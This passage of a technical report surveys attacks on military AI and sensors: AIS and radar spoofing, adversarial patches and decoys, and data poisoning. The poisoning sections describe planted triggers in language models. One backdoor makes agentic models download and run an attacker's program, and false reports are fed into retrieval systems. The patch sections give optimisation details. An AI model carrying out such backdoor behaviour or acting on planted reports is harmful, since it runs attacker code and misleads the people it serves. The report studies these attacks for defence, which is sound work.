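The first experiment used 300 scenes without an attack. Real contacts often confirmed one another, so their scores rose and the loss fell by about 30 per cent. The scores also varied more, perhaps because real contacts that only one sensor detected lost points.

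In the second experiment, a program altered the pixels of 100 images by trial and error until the models found AIS and radar contacts that did not exist. DFCR reduced the loss by 35 per cent, but the false contacts still had an average confidence of 0.54. JPEG compression, an ordinary way of shrinking image files that also removes small changes to pixels, did considerably better against this attack. Walter and colleagues object that its results varied more and that it can erase small, distant boats, which are good reasons not to rely on compression alone.

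The third experiment attacked only the camera model, using patches computed with full knowledge of how the model worked. Adding 197 patches to the model's training examples helped a little. DFCR reduced every false contact to zero, probably because neither radar nor AIS showed anything in the same place.

The fourth experiment simulated AIS and radar spoofing. The team put false AIS messages into the system and added false radar contacts to the recorded scenes, but did not test radar spoofing over the air. They ran 100 examples each with one, three and five false signals. With one false signal, the baseline's average confidence in the nonexistent ship was 0.71, and DFCR's was 0. DFCR's average was exactly 0 partly because it sets a contact's confidence to 0 whenever the penalties exceed the original confidence.

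Most of the advantage disappeared with three false signals, when the average confidence was 0.80 for the baseline and 0.69 for DFCR. With five, the averages were 0.78 and 0.64. The paper's headline claim of "up to" a 100 per cent reduction in loss therefore applies to one false signal. The reduction was about 20 per cent with three and 29 per cent with five.

The sharp change after one signal probably occurs because several false signals can confirm each other. A single false AIS contact has no other false signal to pair with, but three false signals may include an AIS contact and a radar echo close together, and DFCR rewards such a pair.

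Walter and colleagues argue that additional false contacts help the defence by giving the checks more to compare. The results fit this only between three and five signals, but the reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose an attacker forges ships on both AIS and radar with matching positions and sizes, and each forgery has an 80 per cent chance of passing. The chance that five separate forgeries all pass is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so about two times out of three at least one fails and reveals the attack. But DFCR scores each contact separately, so exposing one forged ship does not lower the scores of the other four unless an operator or a further rule connects them.

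An attacker could also add contacts just to overload the system. DFCR took about 0.28 seconds to process a scene, compared with 0.10 seconds for the baseline. Walter and colleagues left overload attacks to future work.

### One AIS contact without a radar echo

Suppose the operator on shore sees an AIS contact reported as a 250-metre tanker five kilometres from the boat. The AIS model's confidence is 0.6. The table shows what DFCR would do with different radar pictures if each check were worth 0.2, an invented figure.

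| Radar at the AIS position | Checks passed | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No echo | None | 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| Echo from a buoy | Match and position, but not size | 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Forged echo the size of a tanker | All three | 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2, cut to 1 |

The operator's radar shows no echo, so the score is zero. Several innocent faults could have caused this:

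- The radar is faulty, or heavy rain or another ship is hiding the echo.
- The tanker is real but somewhere else, because its AIS set is faulty or interference meant for someone else has upset its GPS.
- The boat's own position or heading is wrong, so the software is looking for the echo in the wrong place.
- The contact came over the internet from a simulation. Bergman traced false yachts in the Atlantic to a website for virtual sailing races, whose organiser had sent the positions to a public AIS site.

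The explanation may also be hostile. Someone may have invented the tanker, or its crew may be falsifying its position to hide where it loads oil. An enemy may also be jamming the radar to conceal a real ship, and the cross-check would then have given a score of zero to a ship the boat could hit.

How suspicious the missing echo is depends on how common false contacts are in the area. Suppose the radar misses 5 per cent of real ships at this distance and never shows an echo for an invented one. If 2 per cent of AIS contacts are invented, the chance that this tanker is one of them is

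0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29 per cent.

If 20 per cent are invented, the same calculation gives 83 per cent. DFCR's fixed penalties produce a score of zero in both cases, so in quiet waters the tanker is more likely to be real than its score suggests. The operator should look for it with the camera or call it by radio before steering through its reported position.

### When one attack reaches both sensors

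Walter and colleagues say their method assumes radar is very difficult to spoof. A false AIS message cannot change a radar echo. But *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) lists false radar echoes among known attacks, and Bhatti and Humphreys warn that civil ship radars can be deceived and jammed. A navy may have the equipment to forge a moving echo of the right size, even if smugglers do not.

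If an enemy does forge the echo, the cross-check makes matters worse. In the table, the false tanker's score rises from 0.6 to 1 because the forged echo receives the bonuses meant for real ships. Even a buoy at the right spot raises the score to 0.8. Walter and colleagues added the size check to catch this trick, but with equal weights the two matches outweigh the mismatch. The developer would have to make the penalty for a wrong size larger than the other two bonuses combined.

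For cross-checking, two sensors are independent only if one attack cannot affect both. Suppose that 1 AIS contact in 100 is false, and that a false radar echo appears at any given spot 1 time in 1,000. If the two have separate causes, a false contact will coincide with a false echo in 1 case in 100,000. If half of the false AIS contacts are accompanied by a forged echo, the rate rises to 1 in 200.

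Extra instruments aren't necessarily independent of one another. In 1995 the cable to the GPS antenna of the cruise liner Royal Majesty came loose. The GPS unit switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing, and the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 31 kilometres off course. A second GPS unit became standard afterwards. It protects against a loose cable but offers little protection against spoofing, because false signals that reach one antenna will usually reach the other, as they did on the White Rose of Drachs.

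Although AIS is a radio message and radar an echo, they also share a weakness, because the software needs the boat's own position and heading to compare them. One spoofing transmitter can make all the GPS receivers within reach report roughly the same false position. Real ships' AIS contacts then appear at roughly the same spot while their radar echoes stay spread out around the boat, and the cross-check would rate all of those contacts as less reliable. Interference with the heading sensor can do similar damage. When Wright's experiment targeted the sensor that a radar used for orientation, the radar picture swung wildly.

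The Plymouth system's three models also all search the same combined image inside the computer, so an intruder who can alter that image can change the apparent AIS, radar and camera data together. This may be why DFCR did worse against altered pixels than against patches that affected only the camera model. Checking each sensor's data before the software combines them would remove this shared dependence, but not the dependence on GPS.

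## Image recognition deceived by patches and decoys

The US Air Force uses image recognition to speed up the labelling of reconnaissance photographs, and similar software could one day identify targets for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside its pilots. In June 2020 the Air Force's head of acquisition, Will Roper, described an image that everyone would recognise as an airliner but that a leading machine-learning program labelled a pig, according to FlightGlobal. Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which runs a research programme with the Air Force, had found the trick. Roper added that a program has to assign a label even to something unfamiliar and, unlike a person, cannot detect that the label is a guess.

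DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced an earlier programme, GARD, to defend against such attacks. In 2025 it launched another, SABER, to test them on military vehicles and drones in the field. The public evidence so far comes mostly from simulations and photographs of civilian scenes. In its programme description, *SABER*, DARPA acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in practice in operational settings and that the risks remain largely unknown.

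### How a pattern hides a car

An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in an image and gives each box a score. The display normally shows only the boxes that score above a threshold, so a patch can hide a car by lowering its score below that threshold. To compute a patch, the attacker pastes a pattern onto pictures of cars, runs the detector, and works out how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would change the score. The attacker then makes the changes that lower the score and repeats these steps, often hundreds of times.

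A pattern made for one picture is little use on a real roof, because the camera will record it from a different height or in different light. The attacker therefore looks for the pattern with the lowest average score over many pictures, each with a different angle, size and brightness. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a bare car scores 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.3. Pattern A lowers the score to 0.1 from directly above but only to 0.8 in two slanting views. Pattern B lowers it to 0.25 in all three views. The average score is 0.57 for A and 0.25 for B, so the procedure keeps B, which hides the car in every view, even though A works better from above.

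A patch that someone will print has to meet two more conditions. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, minimised

L(p) = S(p) + 0.01 × NPS(p) + 2.5 × TV(p).

Here S(p) is the detector's highest score in a picture containing the patch p. The non-printability score, NPS, rises when the pattern contains colours a printer cannot reproduce. Total variation, TV, rises when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, so penalising it makes the pattern smoother.

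A patch's effectiveness depends heavily on how much it is smoothed. In a computer test of strips laid around a car, patches made without the TV term lowered the detector's scores by 33 per cent on average. Patches made with a TV weight of 1 lowered them by 81 per cent, but a weight of 40 reduced the effect to 47 per cent because the pattern had become almost a single colour.

Bruce Draper, who then managed GARD, told FlightGlobal that image-recognition programs tend to focus on fine texture, such as the ridges on bricks, so disrupting that texture can sometimes mislead them.

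### GARD and a thousand photographs

When DARPA (2019) announced GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, existing defences each protected against specific attacks chosen in advance by their designers. The programme was meant to produce defences against broad categories of attack. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's researchers left four resources that anyone can use: a testbed, a software toolbox, a set of sample defences for practice, and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches.

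The photographs in *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) are the best public evidence from GARD of how patches perform in the physical world. The team designed 60 patches to fool three public detectors and printed them about 25 centimetres across. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone pictures of them, indoors and outdoors. The patches were meant to make detectors report false objects, such as a person or a suitcase, rather than hide real ones. The team counted a success when the detector reported an object at the patch with a score above 0.30.

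| Detector | Any false object, patch pasted in | Any false object, patch photographed | Chosen object, patch pasted in | Chosen object, patch photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | 43% | 50% | 17% |
| SSD | 70% | 20% | 23% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 78% | 29% | 39% | 3% |

Each row shows patches made for that row's detector. Printing and photographing a patch weaken it. The printer changes its colours, and shade or glare changes them again. From farther away, the camera captures fewer pixels of the pattern. The paper may also bend, as it did in about a quarter of the photographs. The averaging helps only with changes that the designer simulated.

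The comparison probably exaggerates the loss, though. Bigger patches worked better, and the pasted ones took up 5 to 25 per cent of the image, while the photographed ones typically took up about 2 per cent. The "any false object" columns also include mistakes that have little to do with the attacker's calculation, since detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. The columns for the chosen object are better evidence of what an attacker can control, and they show low success rates for photographs.

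GARD still used digital patches in at least one later test. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), a study of patches in a driving simulator, describes how GARD's seventh evaluation pasted patches into finished pictures instead of having the simulator draw them as part of the scene, where the weather and nearby objects would have affected how they looked.

DARPA wound down the GARD programme in 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that some of the programme's tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, called the defences state of the art. The article contains no figures for how often they stop an attack, and the transfer does not show that any military system uses them.

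### Patches on car roofs

Woo and Lee tested patches that hide cars from an overhead camera, which is closer to the military problem. They used YOLOv3, an older but widely used detector, trained on overhead pictures of cars. One patch was a printed sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. Another was a set of strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car. The 7,351 outdoor frames show three cars, parked and moving, in sun and in shade, from the height of a ten-storey building (about 40 metres) and from a drone at about 60 metres. The caption to the outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du, Chen and colleagues, so the measurements may be several years old.

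| Position of the patch | Fall in the detector's score, computer test | Fall in the detector's score, outdoors from 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 66–80% |
| Strips around the car | 86% | 25–57% |

The two columns use slightly different averages because nobody can photograph exactly the same outdoor scene with and without a patch. The strips did best in the computer tests and worst outdoors. They work by altering the car's surroundings, so a small error in placing them or a change in the camera's angle can spoil the effect. A sheet on the roof moves with the car, but its effect still varied widely in the pictures from 60 metres, where the score fell by 25 to 79 per cent.

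These figures measure the fall in the detector's score, not detection rates, which Woo and Lee do not report for the outdoor test. If a bare car scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.3, a fall of 75 per cent lowers the score to 0.23 and the car disappears from the display, while a fall of 25 per cent lowers it to 0.68 and the car is still marked with a box.

Part of the effect may also have nothing to do with the computed pattern, so an ordinary tarpaulin might produce some of it. In the computer test, the detector's accuracy on a standard scale from 0 to 100 was 56 without patches, 20 with random patterns on the roofs and 6 with computed patches of the same size. Random patterns therefore lowered accuracy by 36 points, compared with 50 for computed ones. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the computed pattern. That explanation fits the fall in scores (29 per cent for random patterns, 73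 per cent for computed ones) better than it fits the loss of accuracy. They give no outdoor results for random patterns.

### When the attacker does not know the model

In these tests, the attackers had complete access to the detector while computing the patch, which is called a white-box attack. An enemy might get that access by capturing a drone with the model on board. In a black-box attack, the enemy does not know how the model works, but can compute a patch against a similar model and hope that it also works on the target. Elie Alhajjar of the Army Cyber Institute wrote in AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security* that researchers at the institute had shown many times that attacks can carry over in this way.

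The APRICOT photographs give a rough idea of how much less effective patches are when the attacker doesn't know the detector. Patches made for a different detector produced some false object in 15 to 39 per cent of photographs, compared with 20 to 43 per cent for patches made for the detector under test. They produced the chosen object in at most 14 per cent. Not knowing the model can make little difference, because some detectors are easier to fool than others. Patches made for SSD fooled Faster R-CNN more often than they fooled SSD.

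The attacker's knowledge of the defence also matters. Wang, Lau and colleagues (*ARMOR*, 2026) tested roof patches from two kinds of attacker. The first had the public model the defender had started from, but did not know about the defence. The second had the finished model and knew how the defence worked. For simplicity, they gave the first attacker the same training pictures as the defender, which a real enemy would probably lack.

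During training, Wang and colleagues' defence blacks out everything around the cars, so that the detector cannot rely on the background, and puts random patches on the cars. A final stage mixes in ordinary pictures, because the detector might otherwise learn to report anything that is not black. The method needs fewer than 1,000 labelled pictures, which helps a force that has just moved to unfamiliar terrain. Wang and colleagues report scores above 0.90 for cars without patches, and scores under attack up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences. They also report that tests with printed patches confirmed the gains. Their main setting was a fixed camera above a street.

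A display could instead warn the operator that an image may contain a patch. Braunegg and colleagues trained a patch detector that rarely raised false alarms, but they expected such tools to do less well against new kinds of attack. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) supports this for two recent tools, PAD and NAPGuard. Both did well on the dataset used to train them. In high-resolution street scenes, PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes mistook buildings for patches. NAPGuard's precision fell by half on one common measure. PAD also blacks out anything it identifies as a patch, so a false alarm could hide part of the real scene on a military display.

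### SABER's field tests

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a program that sends a red team, people who play the enemy, against systems the military could field within one to three years. Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, wrote the plan for prospective contractors. It schedules nine months of attacks on a self-driving ground vehicle, then nine months on a small helicopter drone. The team may combine patches with hacking and electronic interference, as long as the attack causes the AI to make an error. In *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model, and he listed the surroundings, the sensors and the data links as other weak points.

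The programme rates the red team's effectiveness with the formula

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose the ground vehicle normally averages 10 metres per second and an attack slows it to 4, so P = 0.4. With T = 0.6, C = 0.2 and equal weights, R is 2.5. If a better attack slows the vehicle to 1 metre per second while T and C stay the same, R rises by a third to 3.3. The team is expected to improve R by 20 per cent by the third experiment with each system, and the goal for the fourth is 40 per cent. For the drone, Bastian's slides use the success rate in normal conditions but the failure rate under attack, so R would fall as attacks improve. The formula works if P uses the success rate in both conditions.

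DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes four levels of access that the attackers will have to the target system, from full knowledge to almost none. They must consider several sensors at once, such as the cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle, and will experiment with attacks that are hard to notice. These conditions are much closer to war than a test with a cardboard square in a park. DARPA also intends to count the effect on decisions by a person who supervises the system, which would be valuable evidence for display designers, but the formula has no separate term for whether that person noticed the attack. Improving defences is outside the programme's scope, although the red team will share what it learns with the people who run the systems.

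Progress has been slow. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) described a 24-month programme and asked for full proposals by May 2025. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software company leading the work on physical attacks, announced a two-year contract in May, so field tests may continue into 2028. Participants need a security clearance and DARPA's approval before they publish anything, so outsiders may learn little from the results.

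### Decoys in Ukraine

Unlike a patch, a decoy can fool a person as well as a model, and its builder does not need to know anything about the model.

In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. A senior Ukrainian official said the copies had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles after a few weeks in the field. Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. The number comes from Ukraine, which benefited from the story, although an American diplomat also remarked that Russia claimed to have hit more launchers than the United States had sent.

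If the account is right, Russia wasted expensive missiles on wooden decoys, but nothing in it suggests that image-recognition software picked the targets. People watching the drones' video could easily have made the mistake without software. A crater beside a decoy is also weak evidence of how the missile was guided, since it may have flown to stored coordinates without using a sensor to identify the target. To establish that a decoy fooled an AI system, an investigator would need the system's record of the label and score it gave the decoy, and evidence that a person or weapon acted on them.

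Car tyres appeared on the wings of Russian bombers in satellite pictures in 2023, and many observers took them for protection against small drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave another explanation, that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Her remark is evidence that the tyres can confuse a model, but it does not show that a weapon ever missed a bomber because of them. Laying out tyres, unlike computing a patch, does not require running a detector.

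### What the operator can see

A patch that works in varied light and from different angles usually has to be conspicuous. Braunegg and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and blatancy. An operator who looks at the plain picture will therefore usually notice the patch, as Danks and Alhajjar both expected.

But the operator has to look in the right place. If a patch creates a false object, the display puts a box around it that the operator can check, but there is no box if the patch hides a vehicle. In the RAND scenario described earlier, people reviewed only what the AI had detected. Cropped pictures of the AI's detections would be useless as a fallback against patches that hide vehicles. The operator needs the whole picture, in enough detail to make out a car roof, and enough time to search it. Woo and Lee suggest looking for odd changes between video frames. If a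 box disappears and then reappears further along a road that stayed in view, the software could mark the gap for a person to examine.

Removing the AI's labels helps much less against a good decoy than against a patch, because a wooden launcher also looks real in the plain picture. Other sensors may help because they detect properties that are harder to imitate with wood and paint.

| Deception | Ordinary camera | Infrared camera | Radar |
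|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch on a truck | A truck with a coloured sheet on it | A warm engine, if the truck has been running | An echo from a large metal object |
| Wooden rocket launcher | A rocket launcher | No warm engine, unless the builders added a heater | A weak echo, unless they added metal reflectors |
| Tyres on a bomber | A bomber with tyres on it | The outline of an aircraft, if it is warmer or cooler than the ground | An echo from a large metal object |

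The infrared picture still needs interpretation. Suppose that half of the launchers in an area are decoys, that 60 per cent of the real ones have warm engines when a drone passes, and that 10 per cent of the decoys contain heaters. The chance that a cold launcher is a decoy is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 69 per cent.

Nearly a third of the cold launchers are real ones whose crews have switched off the engine. A warm launcher has about a 14 per cent chance of being a decoy, and that chance rises as more decoys carry heaters. Inflatech, a Czech company that makes inflatable tanks and rocket launchers, advertises models that imitate the shape, heat and radar echo of the real vehicles.

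## Poisoned training data and planted reports

A patch or a decoy works only while it is in front of a sensor. An enemy can also deceive an AI system through stored data, by poisoning a model's training examples or by planting false reports among the data a trained model will use. The system may then make mistakes even when every sensor is working properly.

The US Air Force had barely begun to prepare for poisoned training data in September 2021, when its intelligence chief, Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, criticised the assumption that training data carried no risk. Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* reports that an officer asked O'Brien which organisation she could join to help defend the service's algorithms, and O'Brien told her there wasn't one.

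### A trigger planted with 250 documents

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in huge amounts of text, much of it from public websites. Anyone who publishes a web page may therefore be adding to the training data. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. A model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs about 260 billion tokens, so an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to control 0.1 per cent of them.

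In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment that challenged this assumption. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models received more text, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran every combination three times.

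Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text. Then came the trigger, a made-up keyword, and 400 to 900 random tokens. The team wanted the model to produce gibberish after the keyword and behave normally otherwise. It measured the gibberish by its perplexity,

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens in the output and pᵢ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50.

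An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of all four sizes by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

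An army that adapts a ready-made model with its own examples could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Souly and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo further so that a trigger would make it answer in German instead of English. The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

### How much harm so few documents could do

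The planted behaviour was gibberish output, which an operator would notice at once, so it resembled jamming more than spoofing. Anthropic calls the behaviour low-stakes and says the team chose it partly because it can be measured without further training. It is unclear whether the same number of poisoned documents would work for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

The 72 models also did not receive the later training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues found that such training almost removed a language-switching trigger from one model and cut the trigger's success rate below 30 per cent in another. But the training examples were German questions with English answers, so they corrected the very behaviour the team had planted, and a defender would not normally know what to correct.

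Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor in models that could run commands on a computer. The trigger made the models download and run a program from the attacker's website. Any file path containing the word "anthropic" could act as the trigger, so the victim's own request might supply it. After three further stages of training on clean data, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt would produce that figure. The model performed as well as an unpoisoned one on ordinary tasks.

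That result took about 500,000 poisoned documents. When the trigger was instead a rare string of characters, cutting the number to 2,500 reduced the success rate from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent in a single training run.

The evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning is mixed. Hu and colleagues' attack worked better on larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested false claims planted in public web discussions and found that larger models kept less of the effect after being trained to follow instructions. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 per cent of the shift towards the planted answer, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. None of these experiments shows that 250 documents could make a large model give subtly wrong military advice.

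### A hidden trigger in a target-recognition model

An attacker can poison an image model's training data so that the model makes believable mistakes. In *The Risks, Challenges, and Potential Opportunities With GenAI*, Schaefer, Tomaselli and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the US Army, warn that poisoning can make a model mistake one vehicle for another or ignore a target.

Suppose an army trains a model on 10,000 labelled pictures, and a contractor working for the enemy has secretly added 100 pictures of military trucks with a white stripe on the roof, all labelled "civilian lorry" (the figures are invented). The model learns to recognise military trucks from the other pictures, but it also learns that a white stripe means a civilian lorry. It works normally until the enemy paints white stripes on its own trucks, which the model then labels as civilian lorries.

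An ordinary test would probably miss this. If a similar stripe appears by chance in 1 picture in 100,000, the chance that a test set of 2,000 pictures contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 per cent.

Even then, a model that is 93 per cent accurate makes about 140 mistakes on the test, and the striped truck would be only one of them. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that poisoned image classifiers scored 92 to 93 per cent on the original test pictures, the same as a classifier trained on clean data.

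The stripe can be much plainer than an adversarial patch because the model has learned to respond to it. An operator looking at the picture would still see a military truck and would have no reason to suspect its markings.

The closest public experiments are civilian. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes hidden triggers in models that classify satellite images, and a test in which a sticker made a driving model read a stop sign as a 100 km/h speed limit. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that physical triggers were far less effective when their position or appearance differed from the training pictures. The contractor would therefore do better to vary the stripes in the training pictures, much as patch designers allow for different views.

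IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to find and remove such triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of finding them. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters, is quick but works poorly on large, complex models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the error to find an input pattern that causes it. This takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests.

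Either search can find a weakness that nobody planted. A model may have learned to associate cows with grass because most of its pictures of cows showed them in fields, and an enemy could exploit that too. According to Reese and colleagues, removing a trigger without damaging the rest of the model remains unsolved. Operators might need a fallback for weeks, because a poisoned model remains suspect until someone replaces it, whereas a drone can escape a GPS spoofer by flying out of range.

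### False reports in a model's reading

An enemy can mislead a language model without touching its training. A system that answers questions about incoming reports typically works like this:

1. An officer asks a question, such as whether the northern bridge is passable.
2. A search program finds the stored reports that best match the question.
3. The software copies those reports into the model's input.
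4. The model writes an answer based on them.

If one of the reports is false, the model may repeat its contents as fact, because the text alone often has no sign that it is false. The enemy could post the report on a website that the force monitors, pass it to an informant or insert it into an ally's network.

A false post does more harm when other sources copy it. If a news site repeats the post and an allied summary repeats the news site, the model may describe the claim as confirmed by several sources. Suppose that, before any reports arrive, there is a 10 per cent chance that a bridge is down, and that a report of its destruction is four times as likely if it is down as if it is intact. One report raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. Five independent reports raise them to 4⁵ to 9, or about 99 per cent, but if four of the five are copies of the first, the chance is still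 31 per cent.

A planted report can also activate a hidden trigger. Hu and colleagues put their rare trigger string into material such as chat messages and log extracts attached to harmless tasks. For 10.5 per cent of these prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

Schaefer and colleagues describe military work that would depend on such reading. Their Army prototype identifies vehicles from sound and ground vibrations and can send the results to a shared map. They propose adding language models that answer an operator's questions about the data, explain the reasoning behind a mission plan and compare courses of action. People would still make the final decision. A false report could affect all three tasks, but the paper does not show that combat units already use language models for them.

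The researchers in these studies poisoned their own language models, and Schaefer and colleagues discuss poisoning as a risk without describing an attack on a military system. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a military that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret, and a well-hidden trigger might go unnoticed.

### Defences against false data

Provenance records, which show where data came from, let a force remove everything it received from a source that turns out to be hostile. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks but consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses. Provenance records also don't show whether a document is true. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the Wikipedia text in a training set.

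Poisoned documents are difficult to filter out because a small number may be enough. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents failed and 250 worked. To bring the number down to 100, a filter would have to catch 90 per cent of the poisoned documents if an attacker planted 1,000, and 99 per cent if the attacker planted 10,000. Hu and colleagues' poison also worked far better as ordinary prose than as sample conversations with an AI, and a filter could recognise the conversations more easily.

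A curated test set contains pictures or questions whose answers people have checked, and the force can keep it secret so that an attacker cannot prepare for it. It can reveal general damage to a model, but it can reveal a trigger, such as the white stripe on a truck, only if the testers thought to include it.

Comparing the model's answers with those of a second model helps if the two learned from different data. Two language models may have learned from the same web pages, however, and if both read the same planted report they may well agree on the wrong answer. Honest disagreements also cause false alarms. If two clean image models choose between "military" and "civilian" and each makes independent mistakes on 7 per cent of pictures, they disagree on

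2 × 0.93 × 0.07 ≈ 13 per cent.

An operator would have to examine about 130 of every 1,000 pictures, and would still have to work out which model was wrong.

### Showing the source reports

For a model that summarises reports, the fallback display hides the AI's summary and shows the original reports with their origin and date. In an invented example, the summary read "Five sources confirm that the northern bridge is down", and all the reports had arrived on the same day.

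| Received | Origin | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 06:10 | Anonymous social media account | The bridge was destroyed overnight |
| 06:40 | News site | Quotes the account |
| 07:05 | Second news site | Quotes the first news site |
| 07:30 | Ally's morning summary | Cites "press reports" |
| 08:00 | Higher headquarters | Forwards the ally's summary |
| 08:15 | The force's own patrol | Crossed "bridge 14" at 07:50 |

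Suppose a summary about a bridge draws on five reports that all trace back to one anonymous account. A sixth report, from a patrol, contradicts them, but the search program misses it because the patrol used the bridge's number instead of its name. A fallback display that showed only the reports behind the summary would leave it out too. Staff therefore need to be able to browse all the reports by time or origin. Otherwise, if the search returns only the ten closest matches, an enemy could hide a genuine report by planting ten that match the question better.

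A report's recorded origin and date do not always show whether it is false. Someone can rewrite a false report without naming its source, so that it looks independent, or send one from a trusted person's stolen account.

The larger problem is reading time, which the AI was meant to save. Suppose a headquarters receives 2,000 reports a day and each takes a minute to read. Reading them all takes more than 33 hours, or the full shifts of at least four people. If staff instead check only the 20 claims a commander is about to act on, and each claim rests on five reports, the work takes 100 minutes. Even this adds to the workload, and Schaefer and colleagues caution that checking an AI's output may demand extra conscious effort from experts. It also would not have turned up the patrol's report. When reports arrive faster than people can read them, removing the summary forces staff to choose which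 ones to open, and they may miss the patrol's report just as the search program did.

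## An experiment with drone operators as spoofing detectors

When a drone's GPS position is in doubt, an operator can check whether the ground in the camera picture matches the place on the map. *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018) measured how well people do this while busy with other work.

The Duke University team wanted to supplement automatic detectors, which raise false alarms and miss some attacks, such as a slow drift that gets past the navigation filter. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) still lists stealthy spoofing of small drones as hard to detect, and mentions spoofing that interfered with US border-protection drones near Mexico.

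### The simulated missions

The participants supervised drones in a simulator called RESCHU-SA. A map showed each drone at its reported position, with its route and targets. A separate window showed live video from whichever drone the participant selected. According to Duke University's description of the simulator, during an attack the map shows the drone's false position while the video shows the ground at its true position.

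Thirty-six people took part, 22 men and 14 women aged 19 to 34. After a tutorial and a practice run, each completed two 18-minute sessions, one with a light load and one with a heavy load. The order varied between participants.

| | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 3 | 6 |
| Targets | 6 | 9 |
| Spoofing alerts | 6 | 9 |
| False alerts among them | 3 | 4 |

The participants' main task was reconnaissance, which meant counting the road junctions in the video whenever a drone reached a target. They also had to steer the drones around 21 danger areas that appeared and disappeared at random. The team had deliberately made the automatic route planner inefficient so that participants always had routes to improve.

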